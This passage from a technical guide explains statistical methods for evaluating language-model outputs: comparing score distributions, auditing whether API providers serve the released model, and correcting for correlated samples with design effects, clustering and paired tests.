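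To use the dip test on ratings, an evaluator can add random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to each one, which turns the bar chart of ratings into a continuous distribution with the same peaks. The p-value depends on the noise, so the evaluator should repeat this several times. Another option is to test a suspected valley directly. Suppose 100 independent ratings from 1 to 5 have counts of 30, 10, 20, 25 and 15, and the evaluator had predicted peaks at 1 and 4 with a valley at 2. If ratings 1 and 2 were equally common, the probability that at least 30 of the 40 ratings in those two categories would be 1s is 0.001. If ratings 2 and 4 were equally common, the probability that at least 25 of their 35 would be 4s is 0.008. A valley requires both differences, so the p-value is the larger of the two, 0.008.

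Pass/fail scores have only two possible values, so there is no shape to test.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Researchers disagree about whether these *emergent* capabilities are real jumps or products of all-or-nothing scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation: training runs for models of the same size split into successes and failures, and the share of successes changes gradually with size.

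One study trained small models from scratch on counting and addition, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. It used 250 runs per size for counting and 200 for addition. The addition models were trained on examples up to length 35 and then tested on problems of length 40. At many sizes, their accuracies fell into two groups, one of failures and one of successes.

Repeating the full training of a large model would have cost too much, so for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The main text reports 80 runs per setting, though an appendix reports 20 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near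 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs formed two groups, one near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored roughly at the guessing level or better. Much of this split therefore comes from differences in answer format rather than knowledge.

The remaining task was to turn English statements into questions, with 80 runs per setting. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. The test sentences distinguished the two. Accuracy for three-layer models had a single mode at around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models each applied a rule consistently but did not all learn the same one.

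The evidence for two modes comes mostly from histograms and kernel density plots. Zhao, Qin and colleagues report dip tests only for the loss (a continuous measure of error) on MMLU and on question formation. The MMLU test gave p < 0.001 at the 10% mixture. They call the question formation result significant but give no p-value. Because the dip test is conservative, the MMLU result is strong evidence from 80 runs. They report no test for the arithmetic tasks, although 200 runs would have been enough for one.

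They also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the modes. For addition, they replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems, and the groups remained. On MMLU, the loss revealed groups among low-scoring runs that accuracy had hidden. The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 runs, by contrast, had one smooth peak.

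On addition, the most common accuracy among training runs jumped abruptly as models got wider or deeper, while the mean rose more smoothly. For example, suppose successful runs score 90% and failures score 0%. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the mean rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see the jump.

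The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs first became common. The mean score across all runs can also mislead. In the counting task, it fell and then rose again as models got wider. The fall came from a lower share of successful runs, since the average score among those runs rose throughout.

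These models were small or partly reset, so the results do not show how often full training runs of large models split in this way. But because runs can split, a few of them are a poor test of a training recipe. If 80% of runs succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome 52% of the time, and a developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

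## Comparing the whole distribution

A model's scores can have the intended mean, variance and skewness and still have the wrong distribution. Suppose the intended formality scores are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05. A model that scores 0.8 on two-thirds of its generations, 0.713 on a sixth and 0.887 on the remaining sixth has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, but uses only three levels of formality. Checking more moments would not solve this, because for any finite list of moments, some distribution on finitely many values matches them all.

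The evaluator can instead measure the distance between whole distributions, without guessing which feature will be wrong. But a test for every kind of difference usually has less power to detect any particular kind than a test designed for it.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

If F and G are the cumulative curves of two distributions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

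D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when every score in one is below every score in the other. For the three-level model, the gap is widest around 0.8, where the intended curve is at 1/2 and the model's curve jumps from 1/6 to 5/6, so D is 1/3.

To test H₀: P = Q, the evaluator computes D between the observed scores and the reference. If H₀ is true, D has the same distribution for every continuous reference, so they all share one set of critical values. The 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n, or 0.136 for 100 generations. With two samples, of sizes n and m, it is about 1.36√(1/n + 1/m). These values are too large if the scores have many ties, and they don't apply if the evaluator first fits the reference to the same scores.

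Model B uses slang 2% of the time, but its true KS distance from the intended distribution is about 0.12, which is below the critical value for 100 generations. The test still rejects H₀ in roughly two-thirds of samples, because sampling error usually makes the observed distance larger than the true one. Nearly all of the gap between the distributions comes from Model B's ordinary replies, which score 0.016 too high on average, rather than from its slang.

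Model G, for example, follows the intended distribution exactly on 98% of generations and uses slang on the other 2%. Its KS distance is only 0.02, because 2% of the scores cannot move a cumulative curve by more than that. The critical value doesn't fall to 0.02 until the sample reaches about 4,600 generations. An evaluator who looked for slang would have a 95% chance of finding some within 149 generations, and if the intended distribution never includes slang, one such reply is enough to refute H₀. The Anderson-Darling test, a relative of the KS test, gives more weight to gaps in the tails and is a better choice when rare outputs matter.

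### The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound

A test result alone doesn't tell the evaluator how large the true distance could be. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound that does. If Dₙ is the KS distance between the observed cumulative curve of n independent scores and the true one, then

P(Dₙ > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Pascal Massart established the exact constants in 1990. The bound holds for every sample size and every distribution, including those with ties. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln(40)/(2n)), which is again about 1.36/√n. With 95% confidence, the whole true curve lies within ε of the observed one.

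| Generations | ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

Suppose 100 generations have an observed distance of 0.09 from the reference. The KS test does not reject H₀, but the true distance could be as large as 0.09 + 0.136, or about 0.23. Estimating the curve to within 0.01 takes more than 18,000 generations.

The one-sided version, which replaces ln 40 with ln 20, gives Scholten and colleagues' limit on leaks. After 100 generations without slang, its upper limit on the slang rate is 12%, compared with 3% under the rule of three.

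### Wasserstein distance and total variation

The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, accounts for how far apart the scores are. It is the smallest average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When each score is a single number, this equals the area between the two cumulative curves. With two samples of equal size, the evaluator can compute it by sorting both and averaging the gaps between scores of the same rank.

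*Total variation* ignores distance along the scale altogether. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. For categories with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, it equals

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The table adds Model H, which never uses slang but scores 0.016 too high throughout.

| Distance from the intended scores | Model B | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
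| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Wasserstein | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Total variation | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Model H is six times as far from the intended distribution as Model G by the KS distance and total variation, though few customers would notice Model H's fault. The Wasserstein distance is the same for both, because moving 2% of scores by 0.8 and moving all of them by 0.016 give the same average change. In a sample of 100 from the intended distribution, chance alone produces a Wasserstein distance of about 0.006, and one slang reply adds about 0.008. The Wasserstein distance is therefore much better at detecting Model G, if the sample contains some slang. It also requires a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. If the score is just a ranking, the KS distance is safer, since stretching the scale doesn't change it.

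Total variation suits outputs with no natural order, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The usual test for such data is Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the observed count Oᵢ in each category with the expected count Eᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)²/Eᵢ.

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and places the correct answer at A in 40 of them, B in 25, C in 20 and D in 15. The developer wanted 25 at each position. χ² is (225 + 0 + 25 + 100)/25 = 14. With three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories), the p-value is 0.003. The observed total variation is 0.15, but a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.07 by chance.

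The chi-square test needs enough outputs in each category; a common rule is an expected count of at least five. Grouping continuous scores into bins makes the test possible but hides any differences within a bin. Nearly every long text is unique, so even two samples from the same model share almost no outputs, and their observed total variation is close to 1.

### The permutation test

The Wasserstein distance has no universal critical value, and neither do most distances between texts. A *permutation test* supplies a p-value for any of them:

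1. Sample n outputs from one source and m from the other, and compute the distance T between the two samples.
2. Pool all the outputs and divide them at random into groups of n and m.
3. Compute the distance between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number of times, c, that the distance is at least T.
5. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

If both sources have the same distribution, the labels on the outputs are arbitrary and the real division is one more random division, which is why the formula adds 1 to both counts. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test controls the false alarm rate for any sample size and any distance, but the choice of distance determines its power. If several outputs share a prompt, the evaluator also has to account for those groups when shuffling.

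### UnpredictaBench: 448 known distributions

*UnpredictaBench* (June 2026) applies the KS test on a large scale. In each of its 448 tasks, which are based on 40 standard distributions, a model must give one random outcome. Some prompts name the distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components that may each be faulty, or include a short program for which the model must give a possible output. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the tasks, and a person wrote the other 50, which cover shuffled lists and unpredictable computer systems.

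The researchers sent each prompt to each model 100 times at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off. They compared the 100 answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using a two-sample KS test. A model passes a task if the p-value is at least 0.0001, and its score, called KS@100, is the percentage of tasks it passes. They also calculated scores using fewer answers.

For N answers and 10,000 reference draws, the largest KS distance that passes is about

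√(ln(2/0.0001)/2) × √(1/N + 1/10,000) = 2.23 × √(1/N + 1/10,000).

The top row of the table shows this limit, and the other rows show the percentage of tasks passed.

| | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KS distance that passes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 88.6% | 77.2% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 74.2% | 42.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 63.0% | 30.8% | 15.2% |
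| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 33.8% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 49.2% | 11.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super had the highest score of the 20 models at N = 100. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

The scores fall because the test gets stricter as N increases; the models' behaviour is the same in every column. A model that always answers with the median of a continuous distribution has a KS distance of 0.5, which passes at N = 10 and narrowly fails at N = 20. Qwen3.5-35B tends to repeat a single number, which probably explains why its score falls so steeply between those two columns.

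At N = 1, every model scores 100% because no single answer can fail, however absurd. With one answer and 10,000 draws, the smallest p-value the exact test can give is 2/10,001, or about 0.0002, which is not low enough to fail. The score therefore doesn't support the interpretation in *UnpredictaBench* that every model can produce at least one plausible value.

### Counting non-rejection as success

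The very low threshold makes good models unlikely to fail by chance. A perfect sampler would fail each task with a probability of at most 0.0001, so across 448 tasks it would average at most about 0.045 failures. With the conventional threshold of 0.05, it could average about 22. A random number generator that the researchers ran as a check scored 100%.

The threshold gives no such protection against passing a bad model. Model B, with its KS distance of 0.12, would pass more than 90% of the time at N = 100. A model that always gives the more likely of two outcomes also usually passes if the other outcome has a probability below about 22%. This may be one reason the two-outcome tasks were the easiest. Models averaged 43% on them, compared with 1.7% on the heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution.

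Low scores on UnpredictaBench are therefore much more informative than high ones. When a model fails a task, its answers almost certainly have the wrong distribution, so the main conclusion that these models are poor at sampling is sound. A pass shows only that 100 answers did not reveal a large error. Reporting each task's KS distance and its uncertainty would avoid treating a small sample as evidence of success. An equivalence test would go further by requiring evidence that the distance is small.

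Some passes hold up under a stricter test. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per task from the small model Ministral-3 3B. It passed 19.4% of tasks when they tested 100 answers at a time and 14.7% when they tested all 1,000 together, which lowers the largest passing distance to about 0.07.

The mixture tasks also need careful reading. Eighty tasks combine two or more distributions, to check whether models can reproduce several modes.

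| Score at N = 100 | Mixtures | Single distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 42.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 4.1% |

The researchers suggest that mixtures are easier for varied models because they are more spread out, so a model can pass the KS test with imperfect coverage of the modes. The calculation supports this. If a mixture has a separate mode at one end containing 15% of the probability, a model that omits it but is otherwise right has a KS distance of only 0.15, and usually passes. Some of the mixtures have only one mode. One published example combines two exponential distributions, whose densities both fall steadily from zero, so their mixture has a single peak at zero. A test for the number of modes would check mode coverage more directly.

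For the shuffling tasks, the researchers had to turn each list into a number, and they used the rank of its first item. A model that picked the first item at random but always left the others in order would pass the test.

The researchers say their measures broadly agree, but the choice of measure can change how models rank. On the text tasks, Nemotron passed 40.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 5.0%. Yet Nemotron did worse on the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture, scoring 0.48 to Claude's 0.25 (lower is better).

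Two other choices inflate some models' scores. First, the researchers discarded unusable answers, including values that the distribution could not produce, and asked again up to five times. Llama 3.2 1B needed retries on 68.6% of calls for the tasks about computer systems. It had the highest score of any model in that category, 59.1%, but the score covers only the answers that were kept. Second, when the researchers asked for lists of ten numbers, Nemotron's score on text and code tasks rose from about 35% to 52%. The KS test assumes independent draws, but a model that spreads out its numbers within each list can match the target more closely than independent draws would.

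### Comparing whole texts with a kernel

All the distances so far need a score or category for each output. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs only a *kernel*, a function k that measures how similar two outputs are. For distributions P and Q,

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are independent outputs from P, and z and z′ from Q. If the two models behave alike, outputs from different models are as similar on average as outputs from the same model, and the result is zero. An evaluator estimates it by averaging k over all pairs of outputs within each sample and between the samples.

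The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Suppose k is 1 when two outputs have the same pass/fail verdict and 0 otherwise. If the models pass with probabilities p and q, the formula reduces to 2(p − q)², so the test compares only pass rates. Suppose instead that k is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. MMD is then zero only if the distributions are equal, so in principle the test can detect any difference. But a sample of long replies may contain no identical pairs, and then the test can't detect any difference at all.

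Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, recommend a kernel between these extremes. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. In a small sample of long replies, identical replies are rare but matching tokens are common, so this kernel gives the test much more information.

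It also misses some differences between models, because the number of matching positions, averaged over pairs, depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" the other half, while another answers "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word has the same frequency at its position in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. The kernel can also exaggerate trivial changes. An extra word at the start of a reply moves every later token by one position, which removes most of the matches.

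### Testing commercial copies of the same model

Gao and colleagues wanted to find out whether companies offering access to an open model run the version its developer released. These companies can save money by *quantizing* the model (storing its weights with fewer bits). They may also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Either can change the output distribution without customers knowing.

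They first ran tests in which they knew whether the model had been changed. They gave each model the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 samples, from each version and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power to detect quantized and watermarked versions was 77.4%. The MMD test with the matching-token kernel did better than tests based on exact matches, and it lost the least power as the replies got longer.

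The median does not show the large differences between alternatives. The test had little power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit versions at this sample size. Commercial services usually return characters rather than tokens, so Gao and colleagues also compared texts character by character, which made the task harder.

| Alternative to Llama 3.1 8B | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 100% |
| 8-bit version | 7% |
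| Watermarked version | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |

A test that could not detect the 8-bit version at all would still reject 5% of the time, so a 7% rejection rate is close to useless. The character-based test nearly always detects when a provider substitutes an unrelated model, but it can easily miss a modest change to the intended model.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and compared it with the original on the Wikipedia passages, this time using tokens. The test's power was above 50% after one pass through the data, even when the examples were code. Updating a model for one purpose is therefore likely to change its outputs elsewhere.

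"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" audited 31 services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models. It compared each service's outputs with those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the released model, at a 1% significance level, and counted a rejection only if the test rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions in both comparisons. It repeated this on ten samples and flagged a service if at least half led to rejection. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

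Perplexity's services failed on every set of prompts. On the Wikipedia passages, the estimated distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the released model was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

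The 20 services that passed may not be faithful copies. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet none of its services failed, which fits the test's low power against the 8-bit version. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

### Testing whether a change affects the outputs

The same approach can test the effect of changing a prompt. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar asked models a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role, such as a doctor or a comedian. They converted each reply to an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measured the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

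This gave them two sets of similarities, one between pairs of original replies and one between original replies and replies given in the role. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets and computed the p-value with a permutation test. The test has to shuffle the replies rather than the similarities, because similarities that involve the same reply are correlated.

For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly. Among the other roles, the comedian and the conference reviewer did, but the child and the robot from the future did not. Rauba and colleagues count this as mostly the right pattern, because they expected only the non-medical roles to change the answers.

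The paper's own checks suggest that the pattern depends heavily on the method. In one check, changes were significant for two of the eight roles when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but for all eight when measured by energy distances, which are close relatives of MMD. In another, changes were significant for three roles with the original embedding model, but for all eight with each of three alternatives. The paper describes the findings as fairly consistent across distances, which is true of the ranking of the roles but not of which medical roles count as having no effect.

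This is expected because almost any change to a prompt, like almost any model update, alters the outputs slightly. A test with a sensitive enough distance or a large enough sample will therefore reject H₀ for every role. Rauba and colleagues also warn that failing to reject H₀ means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no change. To decide whether a change matters, the evaluator has to look at its size and at what differs between the replies.

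A simpler option is to calculate several interpretable features of each text and compare them one at a time. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each of five OpenAI models, along with news stories and tweets. They compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary using two-sample KS tests, and report that this can distinguish between models. With 2,000 texts per model, the 5% critical value of the KS statistic is only about 0.04, so even small differences will be statistically significant.

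Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. Dima and colleagues correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. They also combine p-values using Fisher's method, which requires independent tests. Features of the same texts are often correlated, so the combined p-value can be too small.

### Comparing with human text and answers

Researchers compared language models' output distributions with human ones before chatbots became popular. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, argued that comparing means or variances is a weak test, and used the KS distance and permutation tests instead. They compared generated and human text on features such as document length, the share of very common words and how vocabulary grows with text length. The models matched only some of the human patterns, and how closely depended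 on the model type and sampling method.

For word frequencies, Meister and Cotterell used a measure that they call total variation but define as the largest gap for any single word. The standard definition uses the largest gap for any set of words, which can be much larger. If two authors each use 5,000 words equally often and share none of them, the standard total variation is 1, but the largest gap for one word is 0.0002.

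More recent work compares models' answers with those of survey respondents. According to *UnpredictaBench*, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that further training can bring a model's answers closer to the distribution of human opinions, but the answers still vary too little.

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and 40% choose 1, 10% choose 2, 10% choose 4 and 40% choose 5. One model always answers 3, and another answers 1 or 5 with equal probability. Both models' answers have the same mean as the human answers.

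| Distance from the human answers | Always 3 | 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.2 |

The second model is much closer by all three distances, although it never gives a moderate answer. On a five-point scale, the chi-square or permutation test is a better choice than the usual KS critical values, which are too strict when there are so many ties.

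The number of people limits what any of these tests can detect. With 100 human answers and 100 generations, the usual KS critical value is 0.19, and unlimited generations would lower it only to 0.136. To estimate how much distance chance produces, the evaluator can repeatedly split the human answers into random halves and measure the distance between them. This overstates the chance distance in the main comparison because the halves are smaller than the full sample. Still, if the model's outputs are no further from the human answers than the halves are from each other, there is little reason to reject H₀.

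## Dependent samples

Most of the formulas so far assume independent scores, but evaluators often collect scores in groups whose members resemble each other. A thousand such scores can hold much less information than a thousand independent ones, so an evaluator who ignores the groups will usually get a standard error that is too small and too many false alarms.

### How scores become dependent

The most common cause of dependence between samples is drawing several generations from one prompt. If a prompt is hard for the model, all the generations from it tend to fail together.

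Different prompts can also share a source. Reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, come from only 12 code repositories. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a near-duplicate.

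Cached outputs are an extreme case. If a service stores its reply to a prompt and sends the same text to everyone who repeats that prompt, ten requests produce one generation and nine copies, and the model appears perfectly consistent. Identical long replies at temperature 1 suggest a cache.

Dependence can also make scores less alike, for example when a model spreads out the numbers in one of UnpredictaBench's lists of ten. The average of such a list varies less than the average of ten independent numbers, so a test that assumes independence rejects too rarely.

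### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator samples m generations from each of G prompts, making n = Gm scores. Every score has variance σ², two scores from the same prompt have correlation ρ, and scores from different prompts are independent. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. The m scores on one prompt have m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of their sum is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding up G independent prompts multiplies this by G, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

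Var(mean) = (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the scores were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which equals the proportion of the variance that lies between prompts because two generations from the same prompt have only that prompt's mean in common.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent scores that would give the same standard error. With 200 prompts, 10 generations each and ρ = 0.75, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75, so 2,000 scores have an effective sample size of about 258. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds G/ρ, which is about 267 here. For a pass rate of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√258, or 0.025. The usual formula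 gives 0.4/√2,000, or 0.009.

Published studies show losses of similar size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, has 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 responses are equivalent to 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measures how much Google's Gemini models flatter users, acknowledges that its 8,830 responses to 350 prompts are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and that its confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow as a result.

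Repeated judgements of the same item add even less information, because a judge that misreads a reply once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times. The correlation ρ between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

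A report of failures also has to state whether it counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites the Claude 2 model card, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and counted four prompts (1.2%) with at least one response judged more harmful than a refusal. The share of responses judged more harmful could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one, to 1.2%, if each had five.

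### Clustered standard errors

The design effect assumes groups of equal size. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that works for groups, or clusters, of any size. If sᵢ꜀ is the score on question i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall mean, the clustered standard error is

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄)),

where SE is the usual standard error. The sum multiplies the deviations of every pair of scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

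Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The other two are reading tests. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
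| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the information.

When every prompt has the same number of generations, the evaluator can get nearly the same answer more easily by averaging the scores on each prompt and applying the usual formula to the averages, with n equal to the number of prompts. If the prompts themselves come in groups, the evaluator should cluster on whatever was selected independently. For example, if each independently selected passage has five questions with ten generations each, the evaluator should cluster on the passage, which also accounts for the correlation among generations.

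Some designs have two overlapping sets of clusters. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models adapt their political answers to the user, models answered 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 invented biographies. Answers can be correlated because they share a question or because they share a biography. *Two-way clustering* adds the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by biography, then subtracts the variance clustered by combinations of the two, which the sum counts twice. The large effects remained significant after this correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

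### The cluster bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap redraws single scores, so it treats them as independent. In the example with 200 prompts, it would give a standard error of about 0.009 again. The *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole clusters:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the sample, with replacement.
2. Keep all ten scores for each prompt drawn, and include them twice if the prompt comes up twice.
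3. Compute the mean, or any other statistic.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

This works for statistics with no convenient formula, such as skewness or the Wasserstein distance.

A *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the scores within each cluster. For agents that operate computers, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends redrawing scenarios, then settings within each scenario, then runs. This is much better than redrawing individual runs, but it tends to make intervals too wide, because the average for each scenario already contains the noise from its runs and redrawing the runs adds that noise again. The excess is small when most of the variance lies between clusters, but with ten scores per cluster and ρ = 0, the standard error is about 38% too large.

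Like the ordinary bootstrap, neither version works when the sample contains no failures. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) resamples 40 scenarios, keeping each scenario's two runs together. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had no violations, the paper instead gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 8.81%, using the number of scenarios, 40, as the sample size. An evaluator can adapt the rule of three in the same way. If 200 prompts with ten generations each produce no failures, a cautious upper limit on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than 3/2,000.

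### Shuffling whole clusters

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled data set is as likely as the real one under H₀. Shuffling individual generations breaks this condition when the generations on a prompt are correlated.

Suppose two identical models answer different sets of 100 prompts, with ten generations per prompt and a correlation of ρ = 0.75 between scores on the same prompt. One set will usually be harder by chance, and the model that answers it will tend to score lower. A permutation test that shuffles single generations spreads those from hard prompts roughly evenly over both groups, which makes the shuffled differences too small. The standard deviation of the real difference is √7.75, or about 2.8, times that of the shuffled differences, so a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% rejects about 48% of the time. To avoid this, the evaluator has to keep each prompt's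 ten generations together when shuffling.

The error goes the other way when both models answer the same prompts. Hard prompts then affect both models equally, but shuffling across prompts puts more of a hard prompt's generations in one group than in the other. The shuffled differences vary twice as much as the real one, so the test almost never gives a false positive but misses many real differences. The evaluator should instead swap the two models' generations only within the same prompt. If those generations are dependent, for example because ten numbers came from one response, the evaluator should swap whole responses.

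### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts creates dependence that helps the evaluator. If A and B are the two models' scores on a prompt, the variance of the average difference over n prompts is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n.

If the same prompts are hard for both models, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference between their scores falls. The evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and apply the usual formula to the differences, which accounts for the covariance without estimating it separately. If the prompts come in groups, the evaluator uses the clustered formula instead.

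Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular tests. When two models' scores have equal variance, a correlation of r reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction r. A paired comparison is therefore as precise as an unpaired one with 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions.

Suppose an approved model and its update each give one answer to the same 200 prompts. The approved model passes 160 and the update passes 150. A test that treats the samples as independent gives the difference of 5 points a standard error of 4.2 points and a p-value of 0.23. But suppose the approved model alone passes 15 prompts, the update alone passes 5, and the models agree on the other 180. If neither model were better, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The exact form of *McNemar's test* uses this assumption to calculate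 the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, which is 0.04.

The gain can be larger with repeated generations. In the example with 200 prompts, ten generations and ρ = 0.75, suppose that the two models' true pass rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.035 if the models answer different prompts, but 0.013 if they answer the same ones. The evaluator can then estimate the difference more precisely than either model's own pass rate, which has a standard error of 0.025.

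Applying the design effect to a comparison of models that answered the same prompts makes the comparison worse. *Who Gets Named* does not use the correction to compare its four models, because all of them answered every prompt. *The Granularity Gap* reports that its test statistics are inflated along with its intervals. Applying the design effect of 5.15 to its comparison of three Gemini generations would reduce the test statistic from 294 to 57, but a test that paired the results on each of the 350 prompts gave 243.

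Pairing requires the scores on each prompt, which many developers don't publish. An outsider with only two averages has to use the larger, unpaired standard error.

### Finding groups of similar prompts

Evaluators can cluster by passage or template only if they know which prompts belong together. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that models' results were correlated across the prompts of major benchmarks, and that accounting for this could change the ranking of models. Similarity in meaning explained some of the correlation, and shared points of failure explained some too. Prompts that share a point of failure are harder to group, because a model can fail on prompts about unrelated subjects for the same reason.

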